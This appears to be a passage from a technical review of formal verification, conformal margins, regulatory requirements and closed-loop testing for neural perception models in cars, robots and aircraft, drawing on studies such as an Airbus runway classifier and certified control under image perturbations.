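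Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases until each case is easy to check. Take the small network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ again, and suppose its output must be positive for every $x$ between −0.75 and 0.75.

1. As before, intervals give an output range of [−0.5, 1], which proves nothing because the lower end is negative.
2. The verifier splits the set at zero, where both relu terms have their kink.
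3. For $x\ge0$, the term $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is zero, and the output lies in [0.25, 1]. The other half gives the same range. Both lower ends are positive, so the property holds on the whole set.

If $x$ may go from −1.1 to 1.1, each half gives [−0.1, 1]. The verifier then tries $x=1.1$, gets −0.1, and has a counterexample.

The method is complete because a ReLU network is linear once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, and a linear problem can be solved exactly. But each neuron with an uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion. Verifiers avoid most cases by choosing carefully which neuron to split next and by dropping a branch as soon as its bound proves the property.

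A verifier can also split the input range. As Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) explain in *IoUCert*, this works well when the input has few dimensions, while splitting neurons suits inputs with many dimensions. For example, a brightness change has one free number, so a verifier can cut its range into slices, while noise has a free number for every pixel, so splitting neurons suits it better.

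### A runway classifier from Airbus

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, verified a prototype neural network that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft. The images come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons. It takes a greyscale crop of 32 by 32 pixels and labels it as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not intend to use it in a product as it stands.

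The team checked the model against noise within an $\varepsilon$-ball, brightness shifts and contrast changes. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level by a factor between $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. For brightness and contrast, the team added a layer in front of the network. This layer's only free input is the shift or the factor. Their verifier, Marabou, could then process the combined network like any other.

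A proof for brightness shifts of up to 0.3 also covers shifts of up to 0.2, and a counterexample within the 0.2 limit is also within the 0.3 limit. The researchers' program used this to follow the boundary between proved and refuted settings, and could deduce about 60% of the answers without calling the verifier.

| Change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
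| Noise, 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 | 315 s |
| Noise, 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 | 1,887 s |
| Brightness, 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 | 80 s |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 | 84 s |
| Contrast, 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 19 s |
| Contrast, 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 | 29 s |
| Contrast, 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 | 64 s |

The contrast rows cover all 1,145 correctly classified images. The other rows cover the 1,097 for which the analysis finished within 80 hours.

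At a noise radius of 0.05, almost half the images remained undecided, even though each query could run for more than six hours. Certified accuracy at that radius is 17.5% across all 1,342 test images. The true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 17.5% to 61%.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is hard to predict. But the noise set is far larger, since each of the 1,024 pixels can vary independently by up to 0.05, or almost 13 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. Random camera noise very rarely forms the most harmful pattern, so the 325 refutations do not mean that a noisy sensor would cause that many errors. Elboher and colleagues hope to make the proofs more trustworthy by using a version of Marabou that writes out each proof for checking.

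### From coordinates to overlap

A detector outputs the coordinates of a box, and the requirement is usually a minimum IoU with the true box, such as 0.5. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) prove this in two steps, using a method they later named VerifIoU. A standard tool first bounds each of the four coordinates over the perturbation set. A calculation then takes the four ranges and finds the lowest IoU they allow.

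Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 20 in both directions, so its area is 100. The tool shows that each predicted edge is at most 1 away from the true one. The simple way to continue is to apply interval arithmetic to every step of the IoU formula. The predicted area lies between 8 × 8 = 64 and 12 × 12 = 144, and the shared area between 64 and 100. The lowest IoU is then

$$\frac{64}{100+144-64}\approx0.36$$

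This is too pessimistic, because it combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest. Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the IoU rises as an edge approaches its true position and falls after the edge passes it. The IoU is therefore lowest when every edge is at one end of its range, so only 16 boxes need checking. The worst is the 8-by-8 box, with an IoU of 0.64, so the prediction passes a threshold of 0.5 that it seemed to fail.

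They tested this on a network that outputs one box around a runway in a 256-by-256-pixel colour image. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 918,000 ReLU neurons, more than 100 times as many as the Airbus classifier. At that size, they used only incomplete bounds. The table gives the share of boxes proved to have an IoU of at least 0.5 when CROWN bounds the coordinates.

| Change | With interval arithmetic | With the exact minimum |
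|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast, 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast, 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact calculation makes a large difference and takes negligible time compared with bounding the network. With IBP instead of CROWN, the method proved no boxes. The perturbations are tiny, however: if pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of one brightness step. Boxes without a proof may still be stable, because an incomplete method cannot show that a box is unstable.

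When networks run in sequence, proofs for the whole chain hold only up to the lowest noise level proven for any one of them. In a landing system, a second network would locate the runway's corners inside the box detected by the first. Cohen and colleagues combined their results for the detection network with another team's proofs for a corner network. The detection network withstood noise of 0.0002 on every image they tested, but the corner network had full proofs only up to 0.00000001, so that was the limit for the pair.

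### Detectors that output many boxes

Widely used detectors such as SSD and YOLO start from a grid of fixed anchor boxes and predict how to shift and stretch each one, rather than outputting box edges directly. The final step, non-maximum suppression, deletes boxes that overlap a more confident one.

Converting bounds on a box's centre and size into bounds on its edges before computing the IoU loses information. Suppose a verifier shows that the predicted centre is at most 0.5 from the true centre in each direction, and that the width and height are between 9 and 11. Each edge can then be off by 1, as in the earlier example, which gives a lowest IoU of 0.64. But that value comes from an 8-by-8 box, which the network cannot output because the width and height are at least 9. Brückner and colleagues keep the bounds on centre and size while they search for the minimum IoU. They prove that at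 least one of at most 169 candidate boxes attains this minimum, which is 0.81 in this example.

The proof must also allow for uncertainty about which box will have the highest confidence. If one box has a confidence between 0.6 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could be highest, so both have to pass. A box whose confidence never exceeds 0.5 can be ignored. For each network below, Brückner and colleagues verified 50 runway images that it had detected correctly.

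| Network | Brightness change | Proved | Refuted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 pixels | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 731 s |
| | 0.3 | 9 | 41 | 458 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 56 s |
| | 0.8 | 36 | 14 | 106 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | 0.3 | 42 | 8 | 381 s |
| | 0.8 | 23 | 27 | 535 s |

No query in the table timed out, although the networks have between 8.7 and 11.3 million parameters, probably mainly because a brightness change is described by a single number. The experiments also covered contrast and motion blur, but not independent noise on every pixel. Each image contained a single object, and the team had replaced one type of layer with a linear one to make verification easier. Their tighter IoU bounds narrowed the range by more than half, but total verification performance stayed about the same because these bounds take longer to compute.

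Deterministic certification is still impractical for full-size detectors. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for YOLO with colour images of 640 by 640 pixels. The paper's method therefore gives only a probabilistic result. It runs the detector on randomly perturbed copies of an image, estimates a range for all the outputs, and checks that non-maximum suppression keeps a good box for every output in that range. By the paper's formula, 2,444 copies are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of perturbed images give outputs in the range.

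Simple counting supports a similar claim. If the complete detector finds the object in all 688 random copies, we can be 99.9% confident that it finds the object in at least 99% of such copies. With either method, the remaining 1% may contain exactly the images an attacker would choose. Brückner and colleagues argue that the certificates from Liu and colleagues are unsound even for small models.

### Margins from held-out data

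Conformal prediction leaves the detector unchanged and adds a safety margin whose size is calculated from data. The designer runs the detector on labelled images that were not used in training. For each object, the designer then computes the smallest margin in pixels that would make the predicted box cover the true one.

Suppose there are 99 such objects from separate images, and the 90th smallest margin is 6 pixels. If a new object comes from the same source, its required margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is at most 6 pixels in at least 90% of cases. Adding 6 pixels to every side of every box therefore gives 90% coverage for any detector, no matter how bad its confidence scores are.

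Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend this to a whole detector. The designer chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each image, such as the share of objects that their boxes fail to cover. The program picks the smallest margin that keeps the average loss within a set limit, after applying the same correction as Zhou and Zhu, which in effect adds one more image with the worst possible loss, 1. With 2,500 held-out images and a limit of 5%, their losses may add up to at most 124.

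Setting the confidence threshold first makes the margin harder to set, because a lower threshold keeps more boxes and so changes how much they need to grow. The method computes two thresholds from the same images. For the more cautious one, it assumes the worst about the next image. This threshold keeps more boxes and goes into the finished system. The other keeps slightly fewer boxes and is used to set the margin. A margin that is large enough with fewer boxes should remain large enough with more, so the guarantee holds without a second set of held-out images. The method sets a list of possible classes for each box in the same way.

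The test used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images to set the margins and 2,500 to check them. In the table, "whole objects" counts an object only if the box covers all of it, while "object area" gives credit for partial coverage. "Box size" is the average factor by which the boxes' sides grew.

| Detector | What counts | Target | Measured coverage | Box size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
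| DETR | Whole objects | 95% | 95.1% | 1.58 |
| DETR | Object area | 95% | 94.9% | 1.06 |
| DETR | Whole objects | 90% | 89.5% | 1.32 |
| DETR | Object area | 90% | 90.2% | 1.00 |
| YOLOv8 | Whole objects | 90% | 90.4% | 3.94 |
| YOLOv8 | Object area | 90% | 90.0% | 2.56 |

Coverage was close to its target every time, and small shortfalls are expected because the guarantee holds only on average. The size of the boxes indicates how good the detector is. A box with sides almost four times as long could cover the neighbouring lanes.

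These are also the best sizes for boxes alone. The program must match predicted boxes to objects before it can measure a loss. When it matched them by position, boxes grew by only 6% at the stricter target, but the class lists averaged 44 labels. Matching by a mixture of position and class gave boxes 40% larger and lists of about nine labels.

False alarms are also a problem for a braking system. The guarantee applies only to missed or badly covered objects, and with DETR the thresholds kept between 19 and 26 boxes per image at the stricter target. Andéol and colleagues explain that their approach generally fails for false alarms because the share of correct boxes can go up or down as the threshold changes. SMIRK's limit of one false detection per thousand images would need a separate test.

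### When the images or the conditions change

Conformal coverage is an average over images like the held-out ones. Suppose a sixth of the held-out images show night scenes, and the boxes fully cover 99% of objects by day and 75% by night. Average coverage is the guaranteed 95%, even though the boxes fail to fully cover a quarter of objects at night. If the car does half its driving at night, average coverage drops to 87%. The designer can prevent this by setting separate margins for day and night, or by weighting the held-out images to match the expected mix, but neither method helps with snow if no held-out image contains any.

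A perturbation also breaks the guarantee. If an attack can move every edge of a box inwards by 4 pixels, a 6-pixel margin protects only those objects that needed 2 pixels or less. A robust version therefore calculates the margin from the worst case. Write $s(x,y)$ for the margin that image $x$ needs with true box $y$. For each held-out image, a verifier computes an upper limit

$$\bar s_i\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)}s(x',y_i)$$

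The program then ranks these limits instead of the ordinary margins. Coverage now holds even if someone alters a new image within its perturbation set, and the car does not need to run a verifier while driving. The drawback is a larger margin, particularly when the verifier's bounds are loose.

### What the authorities ask for

In aviation, the main document is a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The published version is Issue 02, from April 2024. A proposed Issue 03 widens the scope from machine learning to AI in general and renumbers the objectives. It was still open for consultation in August 2026, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

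Issue 02 asks for evidence that the model behaves stably and robustly throughout the conditions for which it is designed, including rare ones. Three of its objectives matter most here:

- LM-04 asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data.
- LM-10 asks the applicant to verify the trained model against its requirements.
- IMP-11 asks for the same with the version that runs on the aircraft.

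According to Elboher and colleagues, EASA expects formal verification to become one way of meeting such requirements, but notes that current tools handle only small networks and a limited range of properties.

For cars, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It adds guidance on AI to the existing standards for functional safety and for SOTIF, the standard that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK. It is voluntary, and the manufacturer has to argue why the remaining risk is acceptable. The US braking rule, by contrast, requires track tests of the finished car but no proof about the network.

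Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their lifetime, but sets no minimum figures. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against inputs designed to make it fail. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

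Article 15 does not bind carmakers and aircraft makers directly, because the Act leaves those products to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. The Commission only has to take the article into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws.

### Checking every possible input

A system can use Safety Nets to meet EASA's objectives without an estimate of its error rate. Christensen and colleagues applied the method to simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Large tables already contain the correct advice for every situation, but a full system would need at least 4 GiB of memory, and current flight computers have about 512 MB. Small neural networks can store almost the same information in far less memory.

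The program trains the networks on the whole table. It then runs them on every point in the table and saves each wrong answer, with its correction, in a smaller table. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

| System | Points checked | Network correct | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal manoeuvres | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
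| Vertical manoeuvres | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.8 MiB |

For LM-04, the grid has no unseen inputs, so the gap between training and use is zero. For LM-10 and IMP-11, the program has checked every valid input against the specification. The check would have to use the same arithmetic as the flight computer to support IMP-11 in a real aircraft, since rounding can change a close decision. The usual conflict between accuracy and caution disappears because a less accurate network only makes the correction table larger.

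The guarantee holds only at the grid points. The system rounds inputs between them to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolated. An earlier version of Safety Nets, by another team, covered continuous regions instead. It divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes, ran a fast incomplete verifier on all of them, and used complete solvers on the boxes the first verifier could not decide.

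Exhaustive checking works here because each network has only three or four inputs. With 41 values per input, three inputs give about 69,000 combinations and six give 4.8 billion. A 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image has about $10^{2466}$ possible versions, and no table gives the right answer for each. The method therefore suits functions that come after perception, not the detector itself, and the same is true of the overestimating networks of Gauffriau and colleagues.

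### New scenes and ordinary accuracy

A proof for an $\varepsilon$-ball around a test image covers only the images in that ball. The runway images that Cohen and colleagues verified all show one airport, Reykjavik, in clear weather and from at most 1.08 nautical miles away. Even proofs for all of them would be no evidence of how the model behaves in fog, with snow on the runway or at another airport. Weather is hard to include in the perturbation set because someone would first have to describe mathematically every way rain or fog can change an image.

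If a verifier certifies 56% of a large random sample of images, it would also certify about 56% of new images from the same source. However, the designer cannot tell from this share which new images are safe.

A model with more proofs may also be worse on the road. In Brückner and colleagues' tests, the YOLOv3 network that took larger images was much more accurate than the one that took smaller images. Fewer of its detections withstood strong brightness changes, however, so choosing by the number of proofs would have favoured the less accurate network.

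In an invented example, model A misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary images and 60% under the worst perturbation. Model B, which is easier to verify, misses 4% and 30%. If one encounter in a thousand involves such a perturbation, A misses 2.1% of pedestrians overall and B misses 4.0%. B is safer only if harmful perturbations occur in more than 6% of encounters. That rate may be realistic for a camera under constant attack, but hardly for one that mostly encounters sensor noise.

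## Testing the model inside the vehicle's control loop

In a moving vehicle, the perception model and the controller form a closed loop. The controller uses the model's estimated distance to brake or accelerate, and the car's resulting position determines the camera's next image. A model with a better trade-off between clean and worst-case accuracy on separate images can still make the vehicle less safe. The reverse also happens. With SparseDrive, the new loss reduced collisions but slightly lowered the detection score.

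One reason to test the model in the control loop is that the car sees each object many times. Suppose the car takes ten images a second and has one second to notice a pedestrian. Two detectors that each miss 10% of pedestrian images get the same score in a test on separate images. If the first detector's misses are independent from frame to frame, it misses a pedestrian in all ten frames once in ten billion encounters. If the second always misses the tenth of pedestrians who wear dark clothes, the car hits one pedestrian in ten.

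Errors also matter more in some states than in others. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the model misses a pedestrian 80 metres ahead for half a second, the car still has 72.5 metres in which to stop. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the same delay leaves 12.5 metres, which is too short. One error can also lead to another. A small steering error moves the car towards the edge of its lane, where the view looks less like the training images, so the next estimate may be worse.

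### Robots that drove worse after robust training

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tested this on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away (*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, 2021). One network recognises, from camera images, the gestures that switch following on and off. A second network turns a lidar scan of 541 distances into one of seven movements.

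To stop the robot from ever driving forward into an obstacle, the team used IBP to train the lidar network on whole sets of scans for which "forward" was forbidden. Level 1 covers scans in which three neighbouring rays measure under 20 centimetres and the others measure anything up to 3 metres. At level 2 one short ray is enough, and at level 3 the other rays may reach 4 metres. The team then ran the robot through seven scenarios, such as a narrow hallway and a route around boxes.

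| Lidar network | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

An attack could make the ordinary network drive the vehicle forward when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The other three networks were immune to such attacks but performed worse at the task.

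The team trained the camera network adversarially, using a single-step attack. With perturbations of one brightness step, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 92.8%, but the robot still misread only two gestures in the seven scenarios. With perturbations of two brightness steps, accuracy fell to 71.9% and the robot misread 18 gestures.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error that such training can introduce:

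- A transient error is an isolated wrong output among right outputs for nearby inputs.
- A systematic error affects every input, like a constant offset.
- A conditional error affects one region of inputs and spares the rest.

The team proves that the expected loss is at least as high outside the protected sets as inside them. The proof assumes that training cannot reduce the total loss below the level it enforces inside the sets. That assumption is already close to the conclusion, so the robot's behaviour is better evidence. The camera network's mistakes were spread over all the scenarios, which the team interprets as transient errors. The lidar networks made conditional errors, with levels 1 and 2 failing only while driving forward, close to the situations in which "forward" was forbidden. The team reports no systematic error from the robot.

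In the follow-up paper *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) asked whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained 456 models for three tasks, trying larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

In the driving task, a network predicted the road's curvature from a camera image, and a simulator built from real recordings counted how often the car left the road. Most models trained without adversarial examples completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions, which the training data covered. With strong adversarial training, no model could drive safely, although the larger network and the transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training made the models more robust to small pixel changes but much worse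 at driving in autumn and at night, which the training data did not cover.

The paper concludes that the lost accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude", but its gesture results include an exception. The largest transformer, trained with AWP, reached 88.9% accuracy on new images and 89.7% under attack on the validation images, compared with 94.1% and 0.8% for the most accurate ordinary network. It lost about five points of accuracy and gained 89 points of robustness, though 88.9% is just short of the 90% that the team considers necessary for the robot. The simulated drives did not include attacks, so they measured only the drawbacks of robust training.

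### What later work found

Several later studies are about robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) supports the pessimistic view. It cites an attack with a radius of 16/255 that cut one such model's success rate from 95% to under 5%. According to the paper, adversarial fine-tuning typically restores 10–50% of the lost robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 5–15%.

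*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reports much larger gains. Its method takes the weight changes from training a model to resist attacks on one group of tasks and adds them to a model for another group. With both cameras under attack, the success rate rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on one group and from 10.0% to 68.6% on another. Merging several such weight changes brought the rates to 95.4% and 79.4%. In *RobustVLA* (2025), robust training raised the success rate from 49.3% to 64.5% under misleading instructions, but only from 7.4% to 10.1% with random noise added to the robot's movements.

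*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that adversarial training made end-to-end driving networks more resilient in closed-loop simulation, even against natural image corruption. Lechner and colleagues saw the opposite in autumn and at night. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) varied the traffic instead of the pixels, training a driving policy on dangerous but solvable situations. This cut the crash rate by 26% relative to an adversarial-training baseline and improved route completion. Difficult traffic is part of the driving task, so training on it need not reduce ordinary performance.

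The 2021 conclusion therefore no longer holds in general. Making a model robust to pixel changes still tends to lower its performance on clean images, and these experiments do not estimate how often a vehicle will encounter the attacks or corrupted images that would justify that loss.

### From a safe gap to an error budget

A designer can avoid the guesswork by working backwards from what the vehicle needs. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, did this for a simulated car that follows another. In the simulation's units, the gap must stay between 0.5 and 1.9 and the car's speed between 0.1 and 0.7, while the lead car's speed varies between 0.2 and 0.6. A small network estimates the gap from an image of 24 by 48 pixels, ten times a second. The controller sets the acceleration to

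$$u=0.3617\,(\hat d-1.2)-0.8582\,(v-0.4)$$

where $\hat d$ is the estimated gap and $v$ the car's speed. If $\hat d$ is always 0.1 too large, the car speeds up until the estimate looks right and settles 0.1 too close. Behind a lead car at 0.2, an accurate car settles at a gap of about 0.73, so a constant overestimate could reach 0.23 before the gap shrank to 0.5.

A safety proof must allow less, because the error and the lead car's speed can change at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore computed an invariant set, a set of gaps and speeds that the car never leaves once it is inside, whatever happens within the stated limits. Such a set exists as long as the distance error stays within 0.14. For a true gap $d$, the error again splits into the clean error and the effect of the perturbation:

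$$|f(x')-d|\;\le\;\underbrace{|f(x)-d|}_{\text{at most }0.0730}+\underbrace{|f(x')-f(x)|}_{\text{at most }0.0568}\;\le\;0.1298$$

The second limit holds for perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel. It has to hold for every image the camera might deliver, because nobody knows which images the car will see. To prove it, the verifier compares two copies of the network, one for $x$ and one for $x'$, and tracks the difference between them at every neuron.

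A small example from the paper shows why this helps. Two hidden neurons compute $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+0.5x_2)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_2-0.5x_1)$, the output is the relu of their difference, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If each input changes by at most 0.1, each hidden value changes by at most 0.15, so the output changes by at most 0.3. The true maximum change in the output is 0.2. Bounding the two copies separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1.5, so they might differ by as much as 1.5.

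The total of 0.1298 is within the budget of 0.14, so the car is safe under the stated assumptions. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacked images, the error never exceeded 0.14 at a radius of 2/255. At 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car never reached an unsafe state. At 10/255, the car reached an unsafe state in about 17% of the simulations.

The budget also sets a target for both training objectives. A hypothetical model with a clean error of 0.05 and a perturbation effect of 0.10 would fail despite being more accurate than this one, while a less accurate model with values of 0.095 and 0.03 would pass. A reduction in one part offsets an equal increase in the other, so the vehicle determines the relative weights of the two objectives, which the training problem could not. Both parts are maximum values, however, so a low average loss does not guarantee that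 a model meets the budget.

The clean part is also the weak point of the proof, because 0.0730 is the largest error in a dataset, not a proven limit. An error only 14% larger on a new image could use up the rest of the error budget.

Where the system is too complex for such a proof, a designer can search for the requirement by simulation. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) describe a perception system by a few numbers and find the combinations that keep the failure rate below a limit. For a balanced pendulum, the numbers are the spread of the errors in angle and in angular velocity. Testing a full grid of 441 combinations took 4.4 million simulated runs. Their method also uses results from similar combinations to evaluate each one, and it identified most of the safe combinations after 500 runs.

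They also applied it to cameras that look for other aircraft, using the field of view and two numbers that describe how detection probability falls with range. In one setting, the probability is 75% at 500 metres, 50% just inside 1,000 metres and zero beyond that. A perception team can test the resulting requirement without the rest of the aircraft, provided the simulator is realistic.

### Estimating the crash risk from detection rates

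Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, go the other way and estimate how safe a vehicle is with a given detector. They replace the detector with a table of detection probabilities that a model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of all possible courses of events, can process. They build the table in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
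2. Count the detections in each bin and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability.
3. Widen the interval by as much as the probability changes within the bin, according to a smooth curve fitted to all the data.

If the detector finds the obstacle in 90 of 100 images in a bin, the 95% interval runs from 82% to 95%. If the fitted curve falls by 7 points across the bin, the widened interval runs from 75% to 100%. With many bins, each interval has to be wider still for all of them to be correct at once with the chosen confidence. Narrow bins contain few images and wide bins need more widening, so the designer has to choose a bin width that balances the two.

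The model checker combines this table with a model of the car and its controller, and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of avoiding a collision. "Conservative" here describes the estimate rather than the car. The true probability lies between these bounds with the chosen confidence, provided that the fitted curve does not understate the change within a bin. The model also treats successive frames as independent at a given distance, so it would not cover a detector that misses the same dark car in every frame.

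The team tested the method on emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA, with a version of the YOLO11 detector and a parked red car as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 images for the table, then ran 500 approaches from 50 metres at 20 m/s. The car failed to stop in time in 330 of them, so the true collision rate was probably between 62% and 70%. The method's range contained that rate at every bin width they tried. An earlier method that used the measured detection rates without intervals never did. Without the third step, the new method's range contained the rate only for narrow bins.

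### Correcting the estimate while driving

A vehicle can also add caution after perception. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, trained a second network to list the true states that could have produced each observation. The controller acts on the riskiest state in the list. If the detector reports a car 20 metres ahead and the list runs from 16 to 23 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 16 metres.

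They tested this in CARLA on lane keeping and following another car, with three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 scenarios were safe. With the real perception networks, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the list sometimes omitted the true state, which the safety proof requires it to contain at every step. On test data, the list contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

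The correction runs on every frame. Miao and colleagues measure how much it interferes by how long the route takes, rather than by counting interventions. The 33 rescued scenarios took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In one clear-weather run, the steering stayed close to that of perfect perception except on a short stretch where the road began to curve more. But the clear-weather scenarios, which were safe without correction, also took 2.6% longer on average.

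### Certified control and its cost in speed

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extends randomised smoothing from the network's output to the car's behaviour. The network estimates tyre grip from a camera image, and the controller calculates from this the highest speed at which steering remains stable.

One version classifies the weather and counts errors on the safe side as acceptable. For an image of light rain, "heavy rain" and "snow" are safe answers because they only slow the car. If $a$ is the likeliest answer and $b$ the likeliest unsafe one, then with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ the answer stays safe for perturbations of Euclidean length up to

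$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big)$$

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the model labels 70% of the noisy copies "light rain", 25% "heavy rain" and 5% "sunny". We can certify that the answer stays the same within a radius of 0.30, where "light rain" is guaranteed to stay ahead of "heavy rain". We can certify that the answer stays safe within a larger radius, 0.54, because "light rain" then only has to stay ahead of "sunny".

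The other version estimates the grip as a number and gives the controller an interval. To cover perturbations of length $\sigma$, the interval must span the 16th to the 84th percentile of the noisy estimates. For $2\sigma$, it must span the 2nd to the 98th. The controller stays stable for perturbations of any chosen size, as long as the error of the clean estimate has a known bound. But a wider interval makes the car drive more slowly, and a wide enough one makes it stop.

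In the experiments, the certified version's highest safe speed was only 0.2% to 1.1% below that of the uncertified version without an attack. Under attack, the uncertified version became severely unstable on all three image collections, while the certified one stayed stable. The images came from fixed collections, so the car's movements did not affect the next image. On one collection, an attack meant to slow the car down lowered the speed set using the uncertified weather classifier from 28.5 to 25.4, and smoothing restored it to about 28.

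### How too much caution shows

A parked car has no collisions, so a closed-loop test has to measure progress as well as crashes. These are the signs to look for:

| Sign | Possible cause in perception | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | False detections, or enlarged boxes that reach into the car's lane | Stops and hard braking per hour on routes without hazards |
| Low speed | Underestimated distances or wide uncertainty ranges | Route time compared with perfect perception |
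| Blocked routes | Safety rules that forbid movement near obstacles | Share of routes completed, including narrow ones |
| Frequent handover | Abstention in many short episodes | Handovers per hour and the length of each |

Low speed is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. Suppose a car limits its speed so that it can stop within the free distance it sees, braking at 7 m/s². With 50 metres free, it can drive at up to 26 m/s. If the model reports only 40 metres out of caution, the limit drops to 24 m/s.

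To find out how much perception contributes to extra stops and lost time, the designer can run each scenario three times in a simulator: with the true state, with the model on ordinary images, and with the model on perturbed images. Any increase from the first run to the second comes from the model's ordinary errors and its built-in caution. Any further increase in the third run comes from the perturbation.

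Handovers need to be counted separately, because the share of images on which the model abstains does not determine how often the driver has to take over. At ten images a second, a model that abstains on 1% of them gives no answer on 360 images an hour. The driver takes over once if these form a single 36-second block in thick fog, but 360 times if they are isolated and each one triggers a handover. Software that carries the last estimate forward for a few frames would prevent nearly all of the isolated handovers, but it would also delay the response when an abstention is the first sign of a real problem.
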